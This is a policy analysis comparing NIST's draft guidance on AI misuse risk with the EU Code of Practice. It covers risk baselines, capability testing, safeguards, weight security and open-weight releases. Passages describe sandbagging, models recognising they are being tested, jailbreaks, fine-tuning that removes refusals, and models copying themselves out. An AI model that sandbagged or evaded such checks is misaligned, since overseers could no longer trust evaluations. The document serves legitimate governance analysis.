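One way to reveal accumulated risk is to measure every model against the same baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes this approach. It first estimates the risk without language models, using historical rates, case studies and expert opinion, and then adds the models' effect. In the example, the first two developers would pass, but the third would compare €172,800 with the original €100,000 and find €72,800 of added loss, which exceeds its €45,000 limit.

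It does not settle what the third developer should do. If equally capable models are already public, withholding another may prevent little harm, and the company would be giving up a release because of risk that others created. A developer needs the fixed baseline to measure how much total risk has grown, and the moving baseline to measure how much its own release would add. The best course is to report both and to limit the total as well as each addition. No single company can enforce a limit on the total, so that limit needs a regulator or an agreement among developers.

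Estimating what the risk would be today without AI also becomes harder each year, because defences, attackers and other technologies change. Some dangers have no earlier level of risk to compare against. Nobody could lose control of an advanced AI model before such models existed, so for loss of control the whole risk is added risk.

NIST's second draft leans towards the moving baseline, because it counts existing models among the alternatives. It tells developers to update their estimates when the wider environment becomes more or less vulnerable, which would account for some of the accumulated danger, but it suggests no limit on the total. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a compromise. It accepts comparison with standard tools such as internet search, but not with every available model, because poorly protected models are already widespread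 and comparison with them could make ever more dangerous models seem acceptable.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code has its own comparison rule, which relaxes some requirements for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model so that signatories don't have to repeat expensive work. If a model meets this standard for a particular risk, the signatory can skip independent outside evaluation for that risk and need not give outside evaluators free access after release. If the model meets it generally, the signatory also need not publish a summary of its Model Report.

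A reference model must meet three conditions. First, it must either have been on the market before the Code was published, or have completed the full assessment, been found to pose acceptable risks, and had its Model Report delivered to the AI Office. Second, the signatory must know enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

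The new model has to meet three conditions as well:

- the signatory foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on all relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk;
- the signatory knows of no difference, for example in tools or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

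The Code also calls for a safety margin to account for uncertainty in these comparisons. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

This rule is much stricter than allowing comparison with whatever competitors have released. The Code assumes that a company knows enough about its own models. To compare against anyone else's model, the company needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the weights, which rules out most competitors' closed models. The one-fifth rise in the example would be hard to call immaterial.

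The conditions don't clearly prevent a model approved by comparison from becoming the reference for the next one, so small increases in risk could still add up over a series of releases. If each release added an unnoticed 2% to the risk (another invented figure), the risk would double after 35 releases. That is a much slower increase than in the table, and the company's tiers should eventually stop it because Measure 4.2 still applies to every model. A more immediate weakness is that models released before the Code can serve as references without having gone through its assessment, unless the company has reason to doubt them.

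It is less clear whether a signatory may rely on competitors' models elsewhere. The Code exempts a model from its cybersecurity commitment if a more capable model is already available for download. Williams and colleagues read this as permission to use competitors as a baseline for security, but find the Code ambiguous on whether signatories may do the same for safety measures. One of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair of the expert group that drafted the Code, so the ambiguity is probably real.

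### Who sets the limit?

Fixed tiers can limit accumulated risk only if they are set at the right level, and under the Code each company sets its own. A company could set its next tier so high that no model will reach it for years and still satisfy the rule that one tier must remain unreached. It could also revise its tiers as its models approach them. The Code requires a changelog that explains such a revision, and the company must give the AI Office its unredacted Framework and any update within five business days of approving it internally. The AI Office can therefore see when a company changes a tier, but the Code gives it no standard tier for comparison.

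Companies' records so far support the objection. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify. The Code addresses this defect by requiring measurable tiers, though those tiers can still be lax.

Common tiers would make companies easier to compare and leave less reason to suspect them of judging their own models too leniently. The argument against common tiers is that the science is immature, so a regulator that fixed a number too early might choose a test that soon becomes too easy for models or that measures the wrong skill. The Code's approach lets companies try different tiers and lets the AI Office learn from their justifications, but it requires trusting the companies in the meantime.

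The NIST guidance has the same conflict of interest, because the developer estimates the risk, sets the tolerance and judges whether the risk falls within it. CDT urged NIST to encourage the use of independent experts throughout, because employees have a strong interest in the outcome of a risk assessment. The Code goes further by requiring outside evaluators for most new models, but they test the model and do not decide whether to release it. A signatory must state in its Framework whether governments or other outsiders influence that decision, and it may state that they do not.

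## What must a developer do to test and secure a model?

To judge whether a risk is acceptable, a company must know what its model can do and how well its safeguards hold, which it learns mainly by testing. NIST and the Code call for many of the same tests, but NIST lets the developer decide how thorough they should be. The Code sets minimum standards for testing and for testers' access to the model, and it specifies which attackers a company must, at a minimum, be able to keep out.

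### One closed model, from planning to release

Suppose a company plans a model that will rival the best on the market. It will keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an API, in the EU and elsewhere.

NIST suggests that the company write its threat profiles before training and plan the money, staff and time that safeguards will need. If its forecasts do not rule out a need for stronger safeguards, the company should consider testing more often during development. A signatory to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model is in the systemic-risk category, and at least two weeks before release. That notification is due soon after the company learns that training will cross the compute threshold, so the company will often need a Framework before training ends.

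During training, a signatory must run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points it has chosen in advance. A trigger could be a date, an amount of computation or a stage of development. If the results are worrying, the signatory must look more closely. Before release, it must complete the full cycle of identifying, analysing and judging risks.

In the table below, "required" means required of signatories.

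| Step | NIST second draft | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Advised: threat profiles and a resourced plan before training | Required: a Framework and risk scenarios |
| Test during development | Advised: during training, after it and inside products | Required: lighter tests at trigger points |
| Protect the weights | Advised, if theft would add to misuse risk | Required until the company publishes or deletes the weights |
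| Test for dangerous abilities before release | Advised: cheap tests first, then costlier ones if needed | Required: state-of-the-art tests for each systemic risk |
| Draw out the model's full ability | Advised | Required: at least match what attackers could achieve |
| Bring in outside testers | Advised: consider independence when choosing a red team | Required, with two exceptions |
| Add safeguards | Advised, in proportion to the risk | Required, and robust enough to withstand attack |
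| Attack the safeguards | Advised | Required, as far as the release decision depends on them |
| Decide on release | Advised: consider changing or delaying it | Required: proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
| Watch the model in use | Advised: monitor the API and other channels | Required: monitor, and usually give outside evaluators free access |

### Choosing the tests

NIST's Practice 4.1 covers a model's capabilities, and Practice 4.2 covers whether anyone can get past its safeguards. To measure capabilities, NIST suggests starting with cheap, automated tests and moving to more expensive ones if the results are inconclusive or suggest danger. The cheap tests are mainly useful for showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If it cannot answer basic questions about a subject, there is little point in recruiting volunteers to test whether it can guide them through the hard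 parts.

An appendix on measurement describes ways to test a model. In a question set, the model answers fixed questions, and a program or an expert marks the answers. In a computer environment, the model gets tools and a goal, such as breaking into a practice server, and testers check whether it succeeds. An uplift study measures how much a model helps people who use it as an assistant, often by comparing them with a group that works without it. NIST notes that the contributions of people and models to a task often cannot be neatly separated, so only testing them together directly measures what they can do as a pair.

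Few tests reproduce an actual crime, though an authorised attempt to break into a real computer system comes close. Where a realistic test would be dangerous, evaluators can use a harmless stand-in, test a single step of the task or choose a task that needs similar skills. NIST warns that results from a distantly related task are useful only where a large error is tolerable. A model that fails an easier task will probably fail the real one. Success is harder to interpret, because the real task may contain an obstacle that the test left out.

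The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) welcomed NIST's appendix on chemical and biological misuse but wanted a firmer warning against realistic tests involving dangerous agents that can spread between people. It feared that companies would feel pressure to confirm alarming results with experiments that were themselves dangerous.

Under Measure 3.2, signatories to the Code must run "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations of a model's capabilities, propensities and effects. Question sets, red-teaming and uplift studies appear only as examples, so no single method is compulsory. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to look for behaviour that nobody expected. Appendix 3 adds three standards of quality:

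- **Internal validity:** the result is accurate within the test, for example because the sample was large enough and the model had not seen the questions in training.
- **External validity:** the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test.
- **Reproducibility:** other researchers can get consistent results with the same data and methods.

The Code's glossary defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, which is whatever providers of such models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. A signatory therefore can't defend a weak test by showing that its competitors use it too.

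NIST also recommends keeping test material out of the training data and describing each test in enough detail for others to repeat it. Stanford HAI had asked for more guidance on making tests reproducible. But the Frontier Model Forum (2024), a nonprofit backed by leading AI developers, worried that published test questions can help attackers and can leak into the training data of later models, which would undermine the test. It suggested publishing some of the questions and keeping the rest secret.

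### Drawing out a model's full ability

A model can look harmless if its testers fail to get its best performance. Getting that performance is called elicitation, and methods include better prompts, more computing time, extra training and scaffolding (software that lets a model plan, use tools and try again). NIST recommends putting as much effort as possible into elicitation. If attackers could use more resources than the testers did, the developer should account for the difference when interpreting the results.

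The Code requires signatories to at least match the elicitation skills of the attackers in their risk scenarios and the tools the model will have in planned products. If the company in the example plans to build its model into a coding agent, it can't rely on tests of the model as a plain chatbot.

The Code also requires methods that limit deception during tests, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. NIST's recommendations for capability tests don't mention that possibility and treat a low score as a sign of weak ability or too little effort by the testers. This gap matters more now than it did in January 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites recent developer reports in which models increasingly recognise that they are being tested, and suggests that a dip in the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 might reflect this rather than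 a real loss of ability.

Testers also need a version of the model with few safeguards, often called a "helpful-only" model, because a model that refuses every question about weapons will score zero however capable it is. NIST suggests that developers consider testing the model without safeguards, with them, and inside a product. The Frontier Model Forum argued in its comments on the first draft that testing both the bare model and the finished system gives the most accurate picture. Under the Code, evaluation teams must have adequate access, including to the least protected version where appropriate. They may also need the model's chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and its activations (the numbers computed inside the network as it works).

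### Who does the testing, and for how long

The Code calls for evaluation teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are testing. A PhD in a relevant field, three years of relevant work, or having developed a recognised evaluation method would indicate the right expertise. Teams must have enough computing power, engineering help and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. This is a guide and not a fixed minimum, but a company that gave its testers only three days would need to justify it.

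NIST recommends comparing a red team's skills, time and resources with those of a plausible attacker, but gives no specific numbers. The developer can make up for any shortfall by giving the team extra access or breaking a hard task into parts. The developer should also consider waiving terms of service that would hinder the team.

Signatories must also have qualified outsiders evaluate the model before release. Evaluators count as independent only if they do not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. They must have expertise in the risk and in testing, keep their systems secure, and agree to protect any trade secrets they see. The company can't store or analyse their questions and the model's answers without their permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the next round of tests.

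A signatory to the Code can go ahead without an outside check in two cases. The first is when its model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". The second is when it searched early for qualified outside evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint any. In the second case, it must treat the lack of an outside check as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

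A shortage of evaluators is realistic, since knowledge about weapons is scarce and often closely guarded, according to NIST. But the exception also gives companies little incentive to make the job attractive. A company that offers poor terms may find no evaluators, and the AI Office would have to judge from the company's explanation whether it had searched seriously.

NIST treats independence as one factor in assembling a red team and doesn't make outside testing a separate practice. CDT wanted independent experts involved throughout, but accepted that insiders have advantages, since threat profiles may rest on sensitive information and developers may hesitate to show outsiders how a model works. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and civil society groups, welcomed the Code's requirement for outside testing because outsiders bring a wider range of expertise and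 make the results easier to trust. When the Code came out, CSET judged that the Code's risk-management standard went far beyond what the industry was doing.

After release, signatories to the Code must give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe or safer" exception applies. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. NIST only recommends that developers publicly promise not to sue good-faith researchers or restrict their accounts, and suggests that developers consider giving vetted researchers access to less protected versions.

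### Safeguards that have to survive an attack

NIST and the Code list mostly the same safeguards. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, scan its inputs and outputs, and open access in stages. NIST also lists work outside the company, such as helping to fix software flaws or improve the screening of DNA orders, and limits on what a company's own staff can do with a risky model. The last item on its list is delaying development. The Code includes some newer ideas, such as communication protocols for AI agents and defences against a model that undermines its own safeguards.

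The two documents differ mainly in the standard they set. Under Measure 5.1 of the Code, safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking as examples. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that the model ignores its training to refuse. Fine-tuning attacks can affect closed models too, because some companies let customers train a model further through the API, and a customer could use that service to train the refusals away. NIST recommends considering when to offer it.

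The Code gives no figure for what counts as "sufficiently" robust, but it requires the amount of testing to reflect how much the release decision depends on the safeguards. If a model can't provide useful information about weapons, a weak filter does little harm. If the model could guide a novice through making one and only a filter prevents this, the developer must test that filter with the best attack methods available. It must also estimate how likely the filter is to become less effective over time.

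NIST asks developers for evidence that a safeguard works before they rely on it, but admits that such evidence is hard to get. The second draft of its guidance says safeguards are often brittle, since models will often comply once someone rephrases a request or adds text to it. The task given to a red team should be at least as easy as causing the harm it stands for. If skilled testers fail at the task, the developer has some reason to think that attackers will fail to cause the harm.

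A red team can show that a filter can be broken, but not how much the filter reduces risk when it works. Johns Hopkins proposed measuring this directly by adding groups to an uplift study. Some participants would use a heavily protected version of the model and others a less protected one, and comparing their results would show how much the safeguards help. Neither NIST nor the Code specifically asks for this test, though a signatory to the Code could use it to meet its duty to assess safeguards.

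### Keeping the weights from thieves

These safeguards all fail if somebody steals the weights. NIST's third objective is to protect the model from unauthorised access "(if necessary)". The qualifier reflects the view that only some models pose enough misuse risk to need careful storage. The developer first estimates how much a theft would add to that risk, considering who might attempt it and how its defences compare with existing standards. NIST suggests measures such as limiting access inside the company and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions.

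If a model is safe only while it stays secret, NIST advises developers to build it only once the risk of theft is low enough. If they learn that the risk has risen, they should "adjust or halt further development" until the risk is under control.

Commitment 6 of the Code requires signatories to secure a model throughout its life, unless it is weaker than one already available for download. Each signatory sets a Security Goal that specifies which attackers it intends to withstand. These must include insiders and a reference attacker from outside, which the glossary describes as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.

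That describes a capable criminal group better than a national intelligence service, and the definition excludes states. Signatories must add any other attackers they expect, given what their models can do now and will soon be able to do. A company with one of the world's strongest models would struggle to argue that no government would try to steal it, but the Code lets the company decide whether to include governments.

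Appendix 4 lists the controls. They include:

- a register of every device and place that holds a copy of the weights, with alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device;
- strong encryption in storage and in transit;
- a check at least every six months of which people and programs can reach the weights;
- background checks on staff who may get access;
- sandboxes, or isolated environments, that stop a model from copying itself out;
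- a security team that watches for intrusions and responds to them.

Signatories must also harden the interfaces through which software accesses the weights, for instance by limiting how fast data can leave. Because weights are very large files, such a limit gives the security team time to notice a theft. At one megabyte per second, copying one terabyte would take almost 12 days.

A company can replace any listed control with another that achieves the same aim, and can phase controls in as its model becomes more capable. This flexibility is sensible because a fixed list of products and settings would soon be out of date. But signatories have far less freedom under the Code than under NIST's objective, where the developer decides whether it needs protection.

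### Are the tests good enough to rely on?

Industry groups told NIST in 2024 that the science was not ready. The Frontier Model Forum called it "still relatively immature", but supported the guidance and asked NIST to keep updating it. SIIA warned that lawmakers had begun to write NIST's guidance into statutes, as Colorado had in its AI law, so practices that developers could not yet carry out might become compulsory. Partly for this reason, it argued for labelling such practices "aspirational".

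NIST conceded much of this in the second draft. It called the methods nascent and warned that a model may look dangerous in a simple test but much less so under realistic conditions. It accepted in a footnote that some objectives may not be achievable yet, in which case the practices serve to make progress towards them. It said developers should account for the immaturity of the methods when they interpret results, and update their tests as the science improves.

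Signatories to the Code recognise that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge", but they still have to test. The standard is the state of the art, so it rises as methods improve. Signatories can use a different method if they show that it works at least as well. Where a test may have missed something, the company has to allow for that in its safety margin. Uncertainty therefore counts against release under the Code, whereas under NIST's approach the developer decides how much weight to give it. The Code's approach is better because a company cannot show that a danger is small if nobody can measure it reliably.

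The critics were right about the measurements, though, and the best evidence comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the steps of building a virus. One group of 77 could use leading AI models with the safety filters off, while the other 76 people had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

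The AI group still had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and generally got further through the steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

AI helped novices much more with computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI access raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly four times the odds of a correct answer. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 28% with AI and 5% without. Experts average about 22% on that test and the strongest models about 52%, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), similarly concluded that AI may help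 far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

An attack can succeed only if the attacker completes its hardest step. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that the hardest steps involve hands-on skill and other physical barriers, so better information may do little to help an attack succeed. High scores on question sets can therefore overstate the danger. This supports NIST's advice to clear weak models with cheap tests and follow up with realistic ones. But the strongest models now beat experts on question sets, so cheap tests can no longer clear them.

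The laboratory trial provides little reassurance. It used models from mid-2025, and the models available in December 2026 are much stronger. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. It also tested novices, and a trained biologist might know better what to ask.

Other trials have had mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier laboratory studies with as few as eight or ten participants. In its own trial of 527 red teams, help from AI stayed below the danger threshold overall but slightly exceeded it for radiological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that results depend heavily on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they get. Companies and governments increasingly cite such trials in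 release decisions, often without a clear idea of when the trials' assumptions stop holding.

Time is another difficulty. Hong and colleagues needed 39 working sessions, nearly twice the 20 business days that the Code suggests for an evaluation. A company that wants laboratory evidence before release has to test an early version of the model or rely on results from a similar one.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) shows how a developer may test a model without laboratory work. Reflection had a small group plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, and compared the help they got from an early version of its Beam model with the help from Kimi K3, a rival's model. The study covered one virus, and Reflection reported that the results were not statistically significant. It used them as one input among several and has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.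 A signatory that submitted a trial like this under the Code would find it hard to show that the result applies to the real world, and would need a wide safety margin to rely on it.

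## How does each document treat models whose weights anyone can download?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer filter requests, close accounts or recall copies. It can release a safer version later, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it.

Safeguards trained into a model remain in each downloaded copy, but researchers have repeatedly removed refusal training with modest fine-tuning and little loss of general ability. Training methods meant to resist tampering have often failed once attackers varied their approach. In experiments from 2025, filtering dangerous material out of the training data held up better, because the model had less dangerous knowledge to recover. An attacker can still supply the missing material through fine-tuning or in a prompt. Filtering also helps less against hacking, which relies on programming skills that developers want their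 models to have.

In late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones. So a dangerous ability that closed developers now block with filters will probably appear in a downloadable model before long.

There are good reasons to publish weights anyway. In its comments to NIST, the AI Alliance argued that open weights let outsiders look for flaws that a closed developer might hide, let small companies adapt models, and stop a few large firms from controlling the market. The point about flaws is weaker for AI models than for ordinary software. Users of an open-source program install security fixes because the flaws put them at risk, but someone misusing a model has no reason to install a version that refuses harmful requests.

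### The first NIST draft and its critics

In the first draft, NIST advised developers to widen access to a model, for instance by "releasing its weights", only when they had adequately managed the misuse risk. It warned that sharing the weights could significantly limit a developer's options for monitoring and responding to misuse, yet its next objective asked developers, including those releasing weights, to do both. If the risk was too high, NIST suggested changing, delaying or cancelling the release. If no available safeguard was good enough, it said that not developing the model at all might be appropriate.

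NIST recommended monitoring "where possible" and suggested that developers of widely available models look for other ways to spot malicious use, but it gave no examples. It also said that developers who could not withdraw a model should plan how any misuse would inform their later decisions.

The AI Alliance most opposed the objectives on release and monitoring, which it read as expecting developers to be able to withdraw access, watch how people use a model and moderate its behaviour. It argued that this contradicts the nature of open models and would involve developers in running independent businesses. TechFreedom, a think tank, claimed in *NIST Draft Guidance Inherently Hostile to Open Source AI Models* that many of the safeguards would hinder or prevent open release. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, also warned of harm to open-source development.

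Others wanted guidance that suited more kinds of developers. Mozilla (2024) asked NIST to write for the whole AI ecosystem, including open-source projects and universities. SIIA complained that the draft treated all dual-use models alike and wanted the advice to vary with a model's openness. The Center for Data Innovation also asked for guidelines tailored to both open and closed models.

The complaints were sharper because, four days after NIST released its draft, its sister agency NTIA published a report on open weights. As TechFreedom (2024) pointed out, NTIA had found too little evidence to settle whether the government should restrict open weights. NTIA advised against restrictions for now and recommended that the government keep collecting evidence so that it could act on specific risks.

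Some of the criticism was unfair. TechFreedom and the AI Alliance faulted NIST for neglecting marginal risk, but the first draft told developers to compare the help a model gives an attacker with the "alternative resources" available, including other AI models, and to weigh benefits when setting their limits. However, NIST did not apply this comparison in its advice on safeguards and release.

The AI Alliance argued more convincingly that an objective devoted to keeping weights secret could suggest that secrecy was the responsible choice for every model. NIST had limited the objective to cases where secrecy was necessary to manage misuse risk, but the objective's heading, "Manage the risks of model theft", did not mention this limit.

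The alliance's main proposal was to assign each risk to whoever is best placed to control it, often the company building the application. This is a sensible way to divide work among honest businesses, but it does much less about deliberate misuse, which was NIST's subject. When a criminal downloads a model and runs it privately, no application company is involved, and the only other party with any control is the website that hosted the download.

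### What NIST changed in January 2025

NIST announced that it had revised the guidance to support "proportional application" to open models. The changes run through most of the document.

| Subject | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk | A recommendation on estimating impact | Defines the scope of the whole guidance |
| Keeping weights secret | "Manage the risks of model theft" | "Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary)" |
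| Release | Widen access, including to weights, only when the risk is adequately managed | Base the decision on available safeguards and how well they work |
| If the risk is too high | Modify, delay or cancel the release | Determine whether to modify or delay it |
| Monitoring an open model | Consider other, unspecified mechanisms | Collect reports of misuse and work with hosting platforms |
| Other organisations | Outside the focus | Suggested steps for eight groups, from cloud providers to the public |
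| Last resort | Possibly do not develop the model | Possibly delay developing it |

The new wording on theft responds directly to the AI Alliance. In the second draft, NIST says that unauthorised access generally means an intrusion by someone the developer has not given access. Anyone who downloads published weights has been given access, so publishing them is not a security failure. NIST also removed the warning about weights from its practice on deployment but kept a version of it in an appendix of example safeguards, where it notes that options for rolling back a published model are "severely limited".

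The same appendix suggests releasing a model through an API first, to learn about its effects, and publishing the weights later. The developer can still withdraw the model during the API trial, but the trial cannot show what people will do once they can remove the safeguards.

NIST suggests that hosting platforms, the websites where developers share models, adopt terms of service that reduce misuse and set up systems to monitor and report it. It also suggests that developers of open models work with these platforms to counter versions distributed to increase misuse, which would include a copy altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. CDT thought that platforms such as Hugging Face could also set norms for documenting how developers manage misuse. A platform can delete a harmful version and warn others about it, but it can see only downloads, not what people do with the model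 afterwards.

CDT called the new draft a "marked improvement", and the AI Alliance reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The emphasis on marginal risk probably helps open developers most, provided they compare their model with another open model. A closed model with the same abilities but strong filters and account checks gives attackers less help. The first company to publish weights at a given level of ability could therefore add a lot of risk, even if three closed models had already reached that level.

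### The AI Act's exemption stops at systemic risk

Article 53(2) of the AI Act exempts open-source providers from two of the four general duties. A model qualifies only if its licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, so weights that anyone can download but not freely use or pass on don't qualify.

The exemption doesn't cover systemic-risk models, so providers of open-weight systemic-risk models have the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 as providers of closed ones. This limit is reasonable because publishing a model's details can replace some paperwork but not tests of whether the model is dangerous.

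The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU as placing it on the market, even if the provider charges nothing. The provider is the company that developed and uploaded the model, not the repository's owner. Safeguards that the provider has added or plans to add do not take a model out of the systemic-risk category, but they count towards meeting the duties that come with it.

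A developer can avoid the EU's obligations for model providers by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If another company then builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company becomes the model's provider. It would be responsible for a model it did not train, which gives it a strong reason to choose a different one.

### Who is responsible after someone modifies the model?

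People often modify open-weight models, and the Commission did not want every small change to create a new regulated provider. Under its guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

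If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other. A modifier who crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, a modifier's duties are limited to the modification, and the threshold never applies to the original developer, whose own fine-tuning counts as further work on the same model.

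Suppose someone uses 10^21 operations to strip the refusals out of a model that took 3 × 10^25 to train. That is one ten-thousandth of the 10^25 operations needed to become a provider. The modification may still have increased the systemic risk more than a much larger one that taught the model Finnish. The person might be a provider under the Commission's general test, but clearly would not be under the numerical test. The number is only indicative, so the Commission could depart from it, but an anonymous hobbyist or a criminal is unlikely to notify it either way.

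The Commission defends the threshold by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the provider can be expected to foresee the effects of smaller ones, including fine-tuning that removes safeguards. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. So for now, the company that published the weights is still almost entirely responsible for easily removed safeguards.

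### The Code's rules for open weights

The *Code of Practice* has no separate rules for open models. It lists a model's release strategy and its "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the sources of risk that signatories consider. Measure 5.1 also ties the required robustness of safeguards to "the model's release and distribution strategy". An API filter that is adequate for a closed model may be worthless once the model's weights are published.

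The Code's examples of safeguards include staged access, which can include not publishing the weights "initially", and giving other companies tools for reducing risk. Signatories don't have to use either, but they must show that the safeguards they use are enough.

Under the Code of Practice, a signatory must protect a model's weights from theft only until it publishes or securely deletes them. A company that plans to publish still has to guard the weights during training and testing, because a thief could otherwise release the model before its assessment is finished. It would also be prudent to keep guarding any unpublished versions, such as one trained without refusals for use in tests.

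The Code exempts a model from its security requirements if the model is weaker than one anyone can download. Open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so this exemption could cover many closed models fairly soon after their release. The Code does not explain how to compare two models when one is better at programming and the other at biology. A company would be unwise to rely on the exemption if its model were weaker in general but stronger in a dangerous subject.

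### An open-weight developer in both systems

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and publish the weights under a free licence. It operates in the EU and has signed the Code.

| Step | NIST second draft | The Code | Can the company do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for risks before training | Advised | Required | Yes |
| Protect the weights before release | Advised if necessary | Required, unless a stronger open model exists | Yes |
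| Test with the refusals removed | Advised to consider | Required where appropriate | Yes |
| Use safeguards that survive fine-tuning | Advised to consider | Required, as far as the risk calls for it | Only in part |
| Offer an API before the weights | Advised to consider | Given as an example | Yes, for a time |
| Filter requests and close accounts | Among the suggested safeguards | Filtering given as an example | Only on its own service |
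| Monitor use | Advised | Required | Only indirectly |
| Withdraw a dangerous model | Advised if the risk is extreme | Required as necessary | Only from its own website |

The company can do everything required before release. It knows in advance that the model will exceed 10^25 operations, so it must notify the Commission and prepare a Framework like any other signatory. In some ways, testing is easier than for a closed model. NIST suggests finding the minimum level of access that lets a red team succeed, but here every attacker will have full access, so the company can test with full access from the start. The Code requires it to match the elicitation skills of likely attackers. For an open model, that should mean fine-tuning it towards dangerous tasks and measuring how much it improves at them.

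If those tests show that the fine-tuned model helps a novice little more than a search engine would, the company can publish the weights under both documents. It doesn't matter that the refusals are easy to remove, because the model's safety didn't depend on them. The Code still requires a safety margin, which should be wider for an open model because people will keep finding better ways to use the weights for years and the company can't take them back.

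Tests might show that a model with its refusals removed could guide a novice through a difficult step in making a weapon. The developer of a closed model might be able to justify releasing it by pointing to its filters and monitoring. A developer that wants to publish the weights has only safeguards inside the model, which it must expect attackers to remove. Under the Code, it could not reasonably judge the risk acceptable, so it could not publish the weights, though it could still sell access through an API with strong enough protections. Under NIST's guidance, it should consider changing or delaying the release but could publish anyway.

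The documents diverge again if a rival has already published an equally capable model with no better safeguards. Following NIST, the company might conclude that its own release adds almost no risk. The Code's tiers depend on what the model can do, so the rival's release does not lower the model's tier. The company might argue that its model is "similarly safe or safer", using the rival's as the reference. Public weights help, because the company must know the reference model well. But a recent model from a developer that ignores the Code would not qualify, because it has not been through the Code's assessment.

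After release, the company can follow the Code's monitoring suggestions by watching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media. It can offer rewards for reporting flaws and ask users about problems. Outside evaluators can download the public version, but they also need the version with the fewest safeguards, which the company may prefer to share privately. These methods could reveal that criminals were sharing a modified copy, but they are unlikely to detect someone working alone on an offline computer.

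If the company finds such a copy six months later and concludes that the risk is no longer acceptable, the Code tells it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. The Code mentions changing the licence as one way to restrict it. The company can remove its download page and ask hosting platforms to delete copies, but a new licence will not deter somebody who is already breaking the law. NIST's guidance is more realistic here. It suggests that developers who can't reduce access should plan how misuse will inform their later decisions, which may make the next model safer but won't reduce the risk from the current one.

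### Does either document bar such a release?

NIST never told developers not to publish weights, and neither draft could have stopped them because both were voluntary. Critics could fairly read the first draft as discouraging open release, since it advised widening access only when risks were under control and then recommended controls that open developers lack. But it also included advice for developers whose weights were already public, so a more generous reading is that NIST expected open releases to continue. The second draft is much harder to read as discouraging open release, because a developer can follow it and publish a fairly dangerous model if the developer considers the added risk tolerable and records why.

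The Code is harder to classify, but on one reading it in practice prevents companies from releasing the weights of strong models. Signatories must use safeguards that withstand fine-tuning, which nobody can yet guarantee, and must be ready to recall a model, which they cannot do once people have downloaded the weights. Companies that depend on open release, or think it safer than concentrating power in a few firms, have reason to see these requirements as designed for closed models.

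On the other reading, the Code allows open release and only holds it to the same standard of acceptable risk. The text supports this. Security duties end when a company publishes the weights, evaluators can get access through a public download, and holding the weights back "initially" makes sense only if publication may follow. The robustness requirement also depends on the risk, so a model without dangerous abilities doesn't need tamper-proof safeguards.

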